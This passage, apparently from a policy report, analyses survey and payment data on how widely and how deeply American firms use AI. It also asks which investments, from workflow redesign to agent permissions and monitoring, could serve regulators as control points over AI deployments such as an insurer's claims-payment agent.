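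Applying the latest rates in the table to the employment shares gives an employment-weighted rate of about 34%. That is probably too low, since the biggest companies in the top size class tend to use AI more than the others in that class. The rate is also easy to misread, because it counts all workers whose employer uses AI somewhere, including, for example, the security guards at a bank that uses AI.

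A regulator can use the firm-weighted rate to estimate how many organisations a rule would have to reach, and the employment-weighted rate to estimate what share of the working population those organisations employ.

### Why other sources give higher figures

In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, and found that 69% of the firms used AI. The American part of this work, by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, found that 78% of firms, weighted by employment, used AI in the same months that the Census Bureau was reporting 18%.

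Much of that gap comes from the choice of firms. Companies with at least 250 employees made up 27% of the Atlanta sample and 2% of the Census respondents, according to Allen. John Haltiwanger, an economist who works on the Census supplement, explains in the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026) that the Census data also gave rates of 50 to 70% when his team looked only at larger firms in the industries that use AI most. Allen suspects that the question matters too. The Bureau used to ask about AI use in producing goods or services, so businesses may still think they should report only substantial use. Executives may also feel some pressure to say that their company is using AI.

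The executives reported very little effect from AI. More than 90% said it had not changed employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89% said the same of productivity, measured as sales per employee. Most executives used AI themselves in a typical week, but the average was only an hour and a half. They expected larger effects over the next three years, with productivity rising by 1.4% and employment falling by 0.7%. The survey with the highest adoption rate therefore also provides some of the best evidence that firms' use of AI was shallow.

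A survey of workers gives a similar impression. In the Real-Time Population Survey, which Allen cites, 41% of the workforce had used generative AI for work by November 2025, but only 12% had used it every day of the previous week.

Payment records don't depend on what people tell a surveyor. Ramp, which provides company cards and pays bills for businesses, counts how many of its customers pay an AI company. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half did in September 2026. Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American businesses, and its index misses free tools and AI built into other software. The index also counts a firm with one cheap subscription the same as a firm that spends millions.

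AI companies' own records come closest to measuring depth of use. In *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues studied ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT that a firm buys and administers for its staff. They counted output tokens, the fragments of words that the model produces. Between June 2025 and March 2026, the total grew about sevenfold. Among firms that had signed up by June 2025, it grew nearly fourfold, so existing and new customers each contributed about half of the growth. An adoption rate would miss the growth among existing customers because it already counts them as users.

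Chatterji and colleagues all work for OpenAI or were its paid contractors, and their data covered only one product from one supplier. Token counts are also an imperfect measure of use, since longer answers raise them even if staff ask for the same help as before. Almost all of the use was ordinary ChatGPT rather than agents. An employee who asks ChatGPT for ten times as many drafts deepens the firm's use in one sense, but this doesn't require anyone to connect ChatGPT to the firm's payment system.

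### What firms changed in order to use AI

In both supplements, the Bureau asked AI-using businesses what changes they had made in the last six months in order to use AI, which is in effect a question about complementary investment. In the winter of 2023–24, 50.5% had made none, 20.8% had trained existing staff and 19.7% had developed new workflows. Smaller shares had bought cloud services (12.4%), changed how they collected or managed data (8.0%), or brought in vendors or consultants to install the AI (7.8%).

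Two years later, the share that had changed nothing was higher, at least where a figure is available. *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using AI* (Smith, 2026) reports 63% for that state, with 16% reporting new workflows and 16% staff training. The North Carolina Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* finds that the state closely tracks the national average, so the national figure is probably close to 63%.

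The lower share of AI users reporting changes does not necessarily mean that firms were making less effort to adapt. The Bureau asked the same question about changes in both supplements, but it asked different groups. In the first supplement, the AI users were businesses that used AI in producing goods or services. The second added businesses that used it only for other tasks, such as writing marketing copy, which take less preparation. As a share of all businesses, more firms had made some change by the second supplement. If 5% of businesses used AI in early 2024 and 49.5% of those had changed something, the share was about 2.5%. In North Carolina two years later, it was 37% of 18.9%, or 7%. Part of that increase must come from the broader definition of AI use.

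The same multiplication turns the headline rate into a rough measure of depth, as the next table shows for several answers from the second supplement. The figures on business functions and the number of tasks come from Bonney and colleagues (2026), those on replaced tasks from the North Carolina department, and those on job cuts from Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). The rows on changes and workflows are for North Carolina, and the rest are national.

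| What the business reported, winter 2025–26 | Share of AI users | Share of all businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI in some business function | 100% | 17.9% |
| Used it in four or more functions | 43% | 7.7% |
| Changed something in order to use it (N.C.) | 37% | 7.0% |
| Developed new workflows (N.C.) | 16% | 3.0% |
| AI took over some tasks from employees | 10.1% | 1.8% |
| AI took over more than a small number of tasks | 2.9% | 0.5% |
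| Reduced employment because of AI | 2.0% | 0.4% |

These figures are approximate. The Bureau asked about use in the last two weeks but about changes in the last six months, and state figures have wider margins of error than national ones. The figures also describe the winter before last year's growth, so all the shares are probably higher now. But these limitations can't explain a gap as large as the one between 17.9% and 3%, and the 3% figure is closer to what a regulator of claims agents needs to know.

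The answers also don't show how large each change was. "Trained current staff" could mean a lunchtime talk or a six-month programme. A firm that reported no change may have needed none, or may already have had suitable records and software, like the NHS network that had standardised its systems before the chest-scan tools arrived. In other firms the vendor did the work, and as Bonney and colleagues pointed out in 2024, a business may not realise that a product it buys contains AI.

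Firms' plans are not much help here. In the first supplement, 41.9% of businesses that expected to use AI said they would train staff in the next six months, and 37.6% said they would develop new workflows. Each share is about twice the share of businesses already using AI that had done the same.

Still, AI seems to have had larger effects in the firms that did reorganise. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, businesses that had spread AI across more functions, or had invested more in their operations to use it, were more likely to report cutting jobs. After accounting for those two factors, the researchers found no significant link between job cuts and the number of tasks employees used AI for. Haltiwanger describes the few businesses that cut jobs as the ones making large organisational changes. By contrast, *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) matched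 Ramp's payment records to workforce records for 21,559 firms and found that the heaviest spenders on AI increased employment by roughly 10% after adopting it, while light spenders saw no significant change. Heavy spenders may be firms that were about to grow anyway, and neither study shows that AI caused the difference. Both suggest that an average over all AI users hides most of the variation between firms.

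Complementary investments therefore give regulators a control point over only some AI use. Between half and two thirds of AI-using businesses made no investment that a regulator could attach a condition to. If a rule applied only when a firm trained staff, rebuilt a workflow or reorganised its data, those businesses could go on using AI without being subject to it. That might be acceptable if a firm can do serious damage only after it has reorganised. The assumption is reasonable for an agent that pays insurance claims, because somebody must first connect it to the payments. It is much weaker for a manager who pastes job applications into a chatbot and asks which candidates to reject, since the manager needs only a browser. The official count also misses some of this use. In the second supplement, 22.6% of businesses said their employees used AI for work, while 17.9% said the business itself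 did.

A condition would also apply to many firms. Haltiwanger puts the number of American firms at six million. If North Carolina's rates held for all of them, about 420,000 had changed something in order to use AI, and about 180,000 had built new workflows. No regulator could inspect that many, so it would have to limit the condition to an industry or a size of firm.

### How long the spread would take at this pace

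The logistic method that gave 28 years for electric motors needs only two shares and the time between them. Kent Applied's table gives 17.3% for the two weeks to 16 November 2025 and 24.6% for the two weeks to 4 October 2026, both from the same survey question. The table agrees with the official figures where they can be compared. Its first six surveys average 17.9%, the same as the rate in the supplement, and its mid-April figure of 19.8% matches the Census Bureau's article.

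Over 322 days, or 0.88 years, the odds rose from 0.209 to 0.326, and their natural logarithm rose by 0.444, from −1.565 to −1.120. The growth rate *r* is therefore 0.50 a year, and the share takes 4.39/*r* = 8.7 years to go from 10% to 90%. On this curve, American businesses passed 10% in August 2024 and will reach 90% in the spring of 2033.

Other reasonable choices give different answers.

| Data and assumptions | *r* per year | Years from 10% to 90% |
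|---|---|---|
| First and last surveys | 0.50 | 8.7 |
| Average of first six surveys and of last six | 0.48 | 9.1 |
| November 2025 to mid-April 2026 only | 0.39 | 11.2 |
| Mid-April to early October 2026 only | 0.61 | 7.3 |
| Old question, 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% two years later | 0.53 | 8.3 |
| First and last surveys, if only half of businesses ever use AI | 0.69 | 6.4 (from 5% to 45% of all businesses) |

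The old and new questions give very different levels of AI use but nearly the same growth rate, which is some reassurance that the pace is real. However, the growth rate rose during 2026, whereas for electric motors it fell, and early estimates of how long adoption would take were too short. If AI use keeps accelerating, the nine-year estimate will be too long.

The calculation in the first five rows also assumes that every business will eventually use AI. In the second supplement, 56% of American businesses did not plan to use it within six months, and the most common reason they gave was that AI did not apply to them. That view can change. In the first supplement, 81% of businesses without plans to use AI gave this reason, compared with 63% of such businesses in North Carolina two years later.

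Businesses' own forecasts are a further, imperfect check. Responses to the first supplement implied that 6.6% would be using AI by the autumn of 2024, but Allen's figures put the actual rate that September at about 5.7%. More recently, businesses' forecasts have been too low. In the second supplement, about 22% expected to be using AI by the autumn of 2026, and nearly 25% were. Firms had become better at predicting their AI use six months ahead by late 2025, according to a Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper summarised by TechInformed (2026).

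Nine years is an estimate of how long it will take nearly all businesses to use AI for something. A florist who has written one advertisement with a chatbot in the last two weeks already counts as a user, just as the Connecticut mill with a motor in its basement already counted in the electricity figures. There is no comparable data series for estimating how long deeper use will take. The Bureau has asked about new workflows only twice, each time with a different group of firms. It also replaces its whole sample every year, so it cannot follow one insurer from its first chatbot to its first AI claims agent.

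## What holds a particular deployment back, and for how long

The adoption curve covers millions of businesses, many of which may never use AI for more than drafting and search. A regulator who learns that an insurer plans to let an AI agent approve claim payments needs an estimate for that deployment, based on what the insurer still lacks and how long it will take to put that in place.

### Finding what a deployment is waiting for

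The right unit for studying delay is a single use of AI in a single part of a firm. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, argues that asking whether a firm has adopted AI confuses researchers, because one firm may have many applications that differ in novelty, source and purpose. Delays can also differ within a firm. An insurer can be months away from one use of AI while its staff already rely on another.

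For a given use, the procedure has four steps.

1. List everything the use needs, including things that are not technical.
2. Take each item in turn and imagine that the firm has all the others. If the use could start anyway, cross the item off.
3. Estimate how long each remaining item will take, and note which ones have to wait for others.
4. Find the item that will finish last. Then imagine it done, and see which item would finish last instead.

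The table does the first two steps for two uses in the same claims department.

| Requirement | Assistant that drafts letters to claimants | Agent that approves claim payments |
|---|---|---|
| A model | A subscription | A subscription or contract |
| Knowing where to use it | Obvious to whoever writes the letters | Somebody must decide which claims suit it |
| Claim records | An employee can paste them in | The agent must be able to read them directly |
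| Connection to the payment system | Not needed | Needed |
| Permissions | Not needed, since an employee sends the letter | Limits on amounts and types of claim |
| New workflow | Not needed | Staff handle only the claims that the agent passes on |
| Monitoring | The employee reads each draft | Logs, and somebody to check them |
| Responsibility for mistakes | The employee, as before | Open until the insurer decides |

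Almost nothing holds back the drafting assistant. *From Augmentation to Reconstruction* (Rothschild, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) explains that this kind of help spreads quickly because people can use it without redesigning their work. It also changes less, since a letter written in two minutes still waits for the same approval.

The payment agent needs the other two steps. Suppose the insurer starts everything on the same day and expects to spend 10 weeks connecting the agent to its systems, 4 on permissions, 6 on monitoring and 3 on training. Its lawyers and auditors need 30 weeks to agree on who bears the loss from a wrong payment, so the agent goes live after 30 weeks. If a coding agent writes the connection in one week, the insurer still waits 30. If instead the AI supplier offers a standard contract that settles liability in 5 weeks, the wait drops to 10 weeks, the time needed for the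 connection. With both changes, it drops to 6 weeks, the time needed for monitoring.

These numbers are invented, and real projects are more complicated. For example, an insurer can't test its monitoring until the agent is doing something to monitor, so a 10-week connection and 6 weeks of monitoring may take 16 weeks in total. Still, the example shows why a large improvement in one part of the work can leave the launch date unchanged, and why the date can then move suddenly.

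It also helps to mark which items the agent physically cannot run without. It cannot pay anybody until someone connects it to the payment system. It can run without logs or an agreement on who bears the losses, and a careless insurer might let it, just as hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis tool without a test that would have exposed its flaw. A regulator can therefore count on the time the connection takes whatever the insurer is like, but can count on the time added by caution only if the insurer is cautious or a rule requires it to be.

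### Management practices, earlier systems and knowing where to look

Executives can name their obstacles in a survey, but they rarely know which one would have stopped them on its own. Experiments, or comparisons of firms that already differed in some investment before they adopted AI, are more informative.

Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *More than just plug and play*, used a British survey that scored firms' management practices in 2020 from 0 to 1, based on how they improved their processes, tracked performance figures, set targets and managed staff. They then looked at which of 1,292 firms were using AI in 2023. After allowing for size, industry, age and region, firms with higher scores were more likely to use AI, with a coefficient between 0.24 and 0.27 depending on the other controls. A firm that scored one standard deviation (0.16) above another was therefore about 4 percentage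 points more likely to use AI, in a sample where roughly a third of firms did.

The same score did not significantly predict the use of robots, specialised software or specialised equipment, and it predicted cloud computing less than half as strongly as AI. Coyle and colleagues think AI may demand more of managers because its output varies and people have to interpret it and act on it. They also suggest the difference may reflect how established the older technologies are. Around 70% of the firms already used the cloud, which left little variation for management to explain, and suppliers have had years to make older technologies easy to install. That explanation fits robots less well, because they were about as rare in the survey as AI (8.5% of firms against 8.6%), though Britain may have few robots for reasons unrelated to how firms are run.

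The link was clearest for tracking performance figures and setting targets. It was weaker, and statistically insignificant, for continuous improvement and for employment practices, a category that includes training. A firm that already measures its results can tell whether AI improves them, which makes the next step easier to justify. Coyle and colleagues also suggest a less flattering explanation, that firms that monitor their staff closely want AI to help them do it.

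On this evidence, management is an obstacle to AI use but a weak predictor of it. The regressions account for only about 2% of the variation in which firms used AI. Coyle and colleagues also left out the half of firms that said AI did not apply to their business, so the result covers only firms that already saw some use for it. A regulator could infer very little about an insurer's launch date from its management score.

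Data systems and skills are harder to study, because firms that like new technology tend to buy all of it. During the pandemic, some American firms came under pressure to offer remote work, whatever they thought of it, because many other employers in their labour markets were offering it. Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, used that pressure and a database of nearly all online job postings to isolate the effect of remote work on later hiring for generative AI. When a firm's share of remote postings in 2021–22 was 10 percentage points higher, the share of its postings that mentioned generative AI in 2023–24 was 0.4 points higher. When Schubert compared occupations inside the same firm, the difference was 0.7 points.

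The proposed reason is that remote work forced firms to build things that AI could later use, such as data infrastructure, remote access and security, and to hire people who could manage them. Companies gave investors much the same explanation on earnings calls. The comparison within firms complicates this a little, because a data platform shared by every occupation in a company cannot easily explain why the effect was larger between occupations than between firms. Something about the jobs themselves must have mattered, perhaps that people were already doing them online and in writing. Firms that ordered staff back to the office responded more strongly than others, which looks more like a wish to escape the costs of remote work than readiness for AI.

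The method assumes that competitors' remote work affects a firm's AI hiring only through the firm's own remote work. This might not hold if a firm that competes for workers with technology companies also copies their AI hiring. Schubert controls for industry and pre-pandemic technical skills, and gets similar results using long commutes as the source of pressure instead. Job postings also miss firms whose existing staff took up AI without new hires.

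The cleanest evidence concerns a constraint that firms might overlook, which is not knowing where AI would be useful. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups. According to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, every startup received credits to pay for AI, access to leading models and technical training. The researchers then randomly chose some to receive case studies of how other companies had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on entrepreneurship.

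The startups that saw the case studies found 44% more uses for AI than those that did not, mostly in product development and strategy. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers and had 1.9 times the revenue. They also wanted 39.5% less outside capital, while their demand for staff did not change. Since both groups had the same tools and technical training, the difference must come from knowing where to use AI, or perhaps from encouragement at seeing others succeed. The largest revenue gains went to startups at the 90th percentile and above, so an ordinary firm should expect a much smaller gain.

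This obstacle seems easy to remove, since the programme lasted ten weeks and relied mainly on a set of examples. Many American businesses still tell the Census Bureau that AI does not apply to them, and some may say so only because they have not seen a business like theirs use it. A regulator should not count on this delay, because a trade association could end much of it with a good seminar series. However, the participants were startups, with no old systems and probably few rules to satisfy. Kim, Kim and Koning studied firms that could reorganise quickly once they learned how, so their results may not apply to a hospital.

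Company records can be a harder obstacle to overcome. Castellacci describes how the consultancy KPMG took an AI assistant that the software company SAP sells to anybody, including KPMG's competitors, and gave it KPMG's own records of past software migrations, including 200,000 pages of internal documentation. KPMG had to judge which of three million documents were worth including, but it did not train a model. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving about 90 minutes a day. This is one case, chosen because it went well, but it shows why two firms with the same subscription can have different launch dates, since one may have no such archive.

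Of the possible obstacles, training has the least support in these studies. Employment practices did not significantly predict AI use in Britain, and Kim, Kim and Koning gave technical training to both groups, so their experiment cannot show its effect. None of the studies isolates the effect of permissions, monitoring or liability, so the case that these hold back agents rests on argument and individual deployments.

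### Why the delay might last for decades

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, partly because of how organisations learn. Much of a firm's knowledge is tacit, meaning its people have never written it down. A claims handler may know that one garage always overstates its repair bills, even if the insurer's database doesn't record it. An AI system cannot learn this by reading, so people have to try it on the work, see where it fails and correct it. Narayanan and Kapoor think firms will often have to do this separately, because they don't share their data and privacy law sometimes forbids them to. Where errors have serious consequences, firms must also go slowly. One program taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself, but developers of self-driving cars needed more than two decades because they could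 not let the cars learn by crashing.

Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, compares this view with competing ones and adds some more ordinary obstacles. Firms keep their data in dozens of old programs, often in incompatible formats. Liability for serious mistakes by AI systems is unsettled, and licensing rules in medicine, law and finance limit what these systems may legally do.

Critics reply that AI agents can write software, so they can do the integration themselves. They add that an employer can bring in an AI system as it would a new employee, by giving it an account, the handbook and somebody to ask. They also argue that if old firms are too slow, new ones without old systems will take their customers. Each reply disputes a different item on the insurer's list, so it makes more sense to test them separately than to ask which side is right.

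The two sides are also partly talking about different lengths of time. As with the productivity J-curve, change can be slow across an economy even when each firm's projects are quick. A bank installing an agent in six weeks does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, whose timescale of decades applies to the whole economy. For the same reason, that timescale should not reassure the bank's regulator.

### Agents and engineers that do the integration

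Companies that sell AI had been helping some clients install it for years, and in 2026 they put much more money into this work. On 11 May, OpenAI (2026) announced the OpenAI Deployment Company, which it controls and which started with more than $4 billion from investors. Its engineers work inside a client's organisation. They find where AI could be most valuable, choose a few workflows with the client's managers, and then build systems that connect OpenAI's models to the client's data, tools and controls. The purchase of Tomoro, a consultancy, brought in about 150 engineers. Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026) reports that a second purchase in July brought the total to hundreds.

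Anthropic had announced a similar firm a week earlier with the investment companies Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) describes the firm's customers as mid-sized organisations, such as community banks and regional health systems, that lack the staff to do the work themselves. In July, Hellman & Friedman (2026) announced the firm's launch under the name Ode with Anthropic. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, committed $1 billion to its own unit at the end of June. By August, OpenAI-trained engineers were also joining IBM's consulting teams, as Greiner (2026) reports in *IBM consultants will deploy OpenAI services*.

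The critics can point to all this as proof that integration is getting faster. ICT Business reports AWS's claim that its engineers, working alongside purpose-built AI agents, cut timelines from months to days. But according to Quartz (2026), the AWS unit's engagements run in cycles of about 45 days, with five or six engineers at each client. Some of the programming may well take days, but the whole project takes at least six weeks.

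OpenAI's engagements have taken longer, from several months to several years, with one to five engineers in each team, according to Zhao Ying's (赵颖) summary of a Wall Street Journal report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. At the Spanish bank BBVA, staff had spent months building a tool to analyse credit risk. An OpenAI engineer showed them a different design, in which some AI agents checked the output of others, and the tool's accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%. Engineers who have built such systems before can evidently save a client a lot of trial and error. If accuracy here means the share of answers that were right, the redesigned tool still got one in five wrong.

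In mid-2026, companies with some of the best coding agents in the world were still paying large numbers of people to install them, which suggests that agents could not yet do the whole job. If they could, developers would have good reason to sell them without the engineers, who are expensive and hard to recruit. This may change, since AI companies are presumably trying hard to automate as much of the work as they can.

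Until they do, the supply of engineers limits how many firms can move quickly. AWS says it has thousands. If that means 3,000, in teams of five or six, it can run about 550 engagements at a time and about 4,400 a year. By the figures in the previous section, the United States has about 54,000 firms with at least 250 employees, so AWS alone would need about twelve years to work with each of them once. Other suppliers shorten that considerably, and not every firm needs the help. Still, a regulator could reasonably expect the largest banks and insurers to get it years before small ones do.

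These businesses also weaken one of Narayanan and Kapoor's premises, that each organisation has to learn separately. OpenAI says its investors and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, which should let its engineers see which designs work in many places. An engineer who has connected an agent to one insurer's payment system will be quicker at connecting one to the next insurer's. The startup experiment suggests that even written examples carry over from firm to firm. Suppliers who do this work for many deployers may affect leverage over deployment as well as how long it takes.

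### Bringing in AI like a new employee

Tawil describes the hope that AI systems will act as "drop-in remote workers", which an employer could take on without rebuilding anything. The best argument for this is how well the models do professional work. OpenAI's GDPval tests them on tasks from 44 occupations that take a person seven hours on average. In March 2026, expert judges rated GPT-5.4's work as good as or better than a professional's 83% of the time on a sample of 220 tasks, and developers have released stronger models since.

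But professionals with an average of fourteen years' experience wrote those tasks. They decided what mattered and put it in the instructions, which is much of what a firm has to do before an agent can be useful. A new claims handler learns what matters by sitting next to an experienced one. In principle an agent could learn in a similar way, by reading messages, watching how staff settle claims and asking questions when unsure. The 2026 evidence doesn't show how long that takes in an ordinary firm, or whether staff would cooperate.

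The developers' descriptions of their services suggest that they still rely on people for this part. In Anthropic's example, engineers meet with a medical group's clinicians and IT staff before building anything, because the clinicians know what takes up time in a shift. Developers have reason to make installation sound easy in their advertising, so including a stage of interviews is decent evidence that they need it.

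Forecasts of when AI will reach advanced capabilities also moved earlier during 2026. Faster progress would ease some obstacles to deployment much more than others, though people who expect rapid change often treat it as an answer to all of them. A more capable model will write connections between systems faster, make fewer mistakes and need less instruction, but it cannot sign the contract that makes somebody responsible for its errors. Tawil mentions a survey in which academic economists expected AI to improve significantly by 2030 but did not expect dramatically different economic results. They answered before much of this year's progress and may have changed their minds, but the two views are consistent.

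### Firms with nothing to replace

An insurer founded next year would have no old claims system, no staff to retrain and no workflow to redesign. Some evidence suggests that this advantage is large. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied American manufacturers using Census data for 2017 and 2021, and found that factories using AI in production became less productive and less profitable at first, and gained later. Older businesses suffered most of the early losses. The data predate generative AI and come from factories rather than insurers, but they fit the idea that much of the cost of AI comes from changing existing systems and ways of working.

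*AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) compares American startups from 2020 to 2024 that were built around AI with others of the same age and industry. The AI-native firms were 25% smaller. Engineers' share of the workforce was 13% higher, and the shares of managers and entry-level staff were each about 15% lower. Investors valued the two groups at similar amounts, so the AI-native firms had a higher valuation per employee.

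Valuations reflect investors' expectations about the future, and investors were keen on AI in those years. The comparison is also not enough to establish that AI made the firms smaller, since founders who prefer small teams may be more likely to build on AI. Even so, these firms did not have to replace old systems or redesign established workflows. Kim and Koning find that the firms save on staff mainly by building AI into the product they sell, rather than by adding AI tools to existing work.

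For a regulator, it matters a lot whether new firms can enter an industry freely. Anybody can start a company that writes marketing copy, but a new insurer needs a licence and capital before it can sell a policy, and its customers will want to know who pays if its AI agent wrongly refuses a claim. New firms also affect how quickly established ones act. Rothschild and colleagues argue that established companies will settle for automating parts of their existing work, because that is safer and still profitable, until an entrant shows that a rebuilt workflow does better. They all work for Microsoft, which has an interest in companies believing this, and their paper presents no data of its own. If they are right, a delay that looks stable across an industry could end for most of its companies within a few years, as it did for American factories in the 1920s.

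### Liability, data rights, trust and unwritten knowledge

The critics have the stronger argument about connections between systems. AI agents and experienced engineers are already shortening that work, and a regulator who plans around it should assume it takes months now and will soon take weeks. New firms avoid most workflow redesign, and anyone can copy examples of where AI is useful. The remaining constraints are mostly permission and responsibility, along with some knowledge that is hard to access.

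Liability can hold up the payment agent even after all the technical work is finished. Rothschild and colleagues expect most firms to keep agents in an advisory role until they can inspect what an agent did, respond when it fails and say who is responsible. Making the agent more capable doesn't settle who is responsible, but a contract can. If a large AI supplier agreed to cover losses from wrong payments, that might remove the obstacle for thousands of insurers almost at once. If the obstacle is a licensing rule, a legislature or licensing body has to change it, which usually takes much longer and happens in public.

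Data rights are a similar constraint. A coding agent might connect a hospital's records to an outside model in an hour, but the hospital would still need the right to send them there, which depends on privacy law, what patients agreed to and contracts with the companies that hold the data. Running the model on the hospital's own computers would avoid some of these restrictions. Messy data is a different problem, and AI can help clean it up, so when a firm says its data is not ready, it is useful to ask which problem it means.

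Trust ought to grow as systems become more reliable, but it does so unevenly. Tawil points out that if a model is right 99% of the time and nobody can tell which answers are wrong, people may still have to check all of them. Going from 95% to 99% then saves almost no labour. The saving comes when the firm can tell which cases are risky, or when mistakes cost little to fix afterwards. BBVA is trying to identify the risky cases by using agents to check other agents. An insurer can limit the cost of mistakes by letting its agent approve only small claims, so the need for trust is likely to delay the first £200 payment much less than the first £200,000 one.

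Unwritten knowledge is probably the longest-lasting obstacle to using an agent well, but one of the weakest obstacles to using it at all. The insurer can switch on its agent without telling it about the garage that overstates its bills, and will pay too much until somebody notices. To avoid this, the insurer has to interview its claims handlers, compare the agent's decisions with theirs for a while and write down the reasons where they differ. That could take a few weeks for one type of claim and much longer for the rare cases that only one or two people remember. Any later agent can use the written reasons, so the department's second deployment will have less to wait for.

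## Testing each investment as a control point

Before its payment agent can go live, the insurer has to connect it to the claim records, give it permissions, monitor it and prepare the staff. Some of these steps would make poor control points for a regulator to set conditions on. Sastry and colleagues devised their four properties for chips and the other inputs to AI development, so two of the properties need small changes to fit what a deployer builds. Here, an investment is detectable if an outsider can tell whether the firm has made it properly, and excludable if somebody can stop the AI system from running by withholding it.

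| Investment | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Supplied by few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow redesign | Low: it happens inside the firm | Low: the firm needs nobody's consent | Low: changes have no common unit | Low: each firm does its own |
| Staff training | Medium: records show attendance, not skill | Low: AI runs with untrained staff | Medium: hours are easy to count, competence is not | Low: many firms train in-house |
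| Data systems | Medium: cloud providers and data protection authorities each see part | Medium: others can refuse data, but not the firm's own records | Medium: volume is a poor guide to risk | Medium: three companies take 61% of cloud spending |
| Agent identity and permissions | Medium: high for registered agents, low for agents on a borrowed login | High: a payment system can refuse the agent | High: amounts, actions and expiry times | Medium: several vendors, common standards |
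| Evaluation and monitoring | Medium: reports exist, but the deployer writes them | Low: AI runs without them | Medium: error rates depend on what the deployer counts | Low: each firm does its own |

These ratings are judgements, as were those of Sastry and colleagues. The evidence is strongest for data systems and agent identity. The other ratings are based more on argument and on what happened in the NHS chest-scan programme.

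### Workflow redesign and staff training

Rothschild and colleagues divide the use of AI into three kinds. In augmentation, AI speeds up single tasks; in automation, it takes over routine ones; and in reconstruction, a firm reorders or drops steps in its workflow to suit what AI can do. They expect reconstruction to have the largest effects, so workflow redesign is the investment a regulator would most want to control.

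Workflow redesign is the hardest of the three investments to observe. Some NHS hospitals told their radiologists to finish reading a scan before looking at the AI's reading. An inspector could find that rule in a procedure document but would have to watch the radiologists to learn whether they followed it. The hospitals also needed nothing from outside to make the change, so no outsider could have stopped it by withholding a resource.

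Software can make such a rule easier to check. If the image archive hid the AI's reading until the radiologist had filed a report, timestamps would show an inspector which came first for every scan, but not how carefully the radiologist had examined it. Rothschild and colleagues expect rebuilt workflows to turn some steps into "auditable constraints" of this kind.

Training leaves more records, such as attendance lists, course materials and test scores. From these an auditor can tell who completed a course, when, what it covered and whether they passed, but not whether they would notice a wrong answer at the end of a long shift. A firm that only wants the records can get them with slides and a quiz that staff click through.

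Even sincere training may do little to change how staff behave. In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 article from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo point out that for as long as passwords have existed, security specialists have told people not to share them. Yet people now commonly hand their login details to AI agents. Fisher and Galluzzo also describe a known attack in which criminals send login requests to someone's phone until the person approves one just to stop them. They expect staff to develop the same habit if agents ask for permission too often.

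Testing what staff do is more informative than checking which training they attended. An auditor could plant claims that the agent has decided wrongly and see whether the reviewer catches them. If the reviewer catches all 30 of 30 planted errors, the auditor can be 95% confident that the reviewer misses fewer than about 10%. Showing a miss rate below 1% would require the reviewer to catch all of about 300 planted errors. The test takes a lot of work and is valid only if the reviewer cannot tell which claims were planted, but it is much harder to fake than attendance.

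Training would also be a better control point if a firm's software enforced it. One NHS hospital relied on a training log instead because it did not set access to its diagnostic system individually. A hospital with individual access controls could have the system block anyone without a current training pass, making the training requirement as hard to avoid as a password.

### Data systems

Cloud providers and data protection authorities can each learn something about a firm's data systems from outside. A cloud provider knows which customer rents a database, how much the customer stores and which other services the customer connects, though it does not normally look at the contents. A data protection authority can ask what personal data the firm holds and why, and in Europe it can forbid a particular use. Together they could detect that an insurer had connected its claim records to an AI model.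 They would not learn much about the model's effects from the number of records, since a model that summarizes ten million old claims may matter less than one that refuses ten.

The cloud market is concentrated, but much less so than the chip market. Synergy Research Group calculated that Amazon had 26% of world spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, a total of 61% (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*). The same three companies had a combined 61%, 62% and 63% in the third quarters of 2023, 2024 and 2025 (Synergy Research Group, 2025, *Cloud Market Share Trends*). Their combined share has hardly moved in three years, although newcomers such as Anthropic and SpaceX have entered the top ten. Specialist data companies such as Snowflake and Databricks have about 1% each.

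Much of the world's computing also happens outside the three largest cloud providers. According to TechTarget's *The big three grab two-thirds of $107B cloud market in Q3*, the research firm Omdia found that 36% of workloads ran in the cloud in 2025 and an equal share ran on firms' own premises. The three largest providers took about 63% of cloud spending, so if workloads are split the same way, they hosted about 23% of all workloads. Their share of AI work is probably higher, because few firms own the chips to run the largest models. Still, an insurer that keeps its claims data on its own machines could escape a condition that applied only to cloud storage.

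Withholding data works best as a control when the data belongs to someone other than the company that wants to use it. A hospital group can refuse to let a supplier use its patients' scans, and a regulator can set terms for that permission. The insurer already has its own claim records, so others can only forbid particular uses of them.

### Agent identity and access permissions

An AI agent acts through other software. To pay a claim, it has to send a request to the payment system, which can reject it. Permissions are the only one of the five investments where a rejection stops the agent regardless of what the firm's managers prefer.

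*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper for NIST by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), sets out the parts of such a system. The insurer gives the agent its own identity so that the insurer's systems can distinguish it from an employee. The agent proves that identity through authentication, and authorization determines what it may do. Delegation links the agent to the person it is acting for, and logging records which agent took each action.

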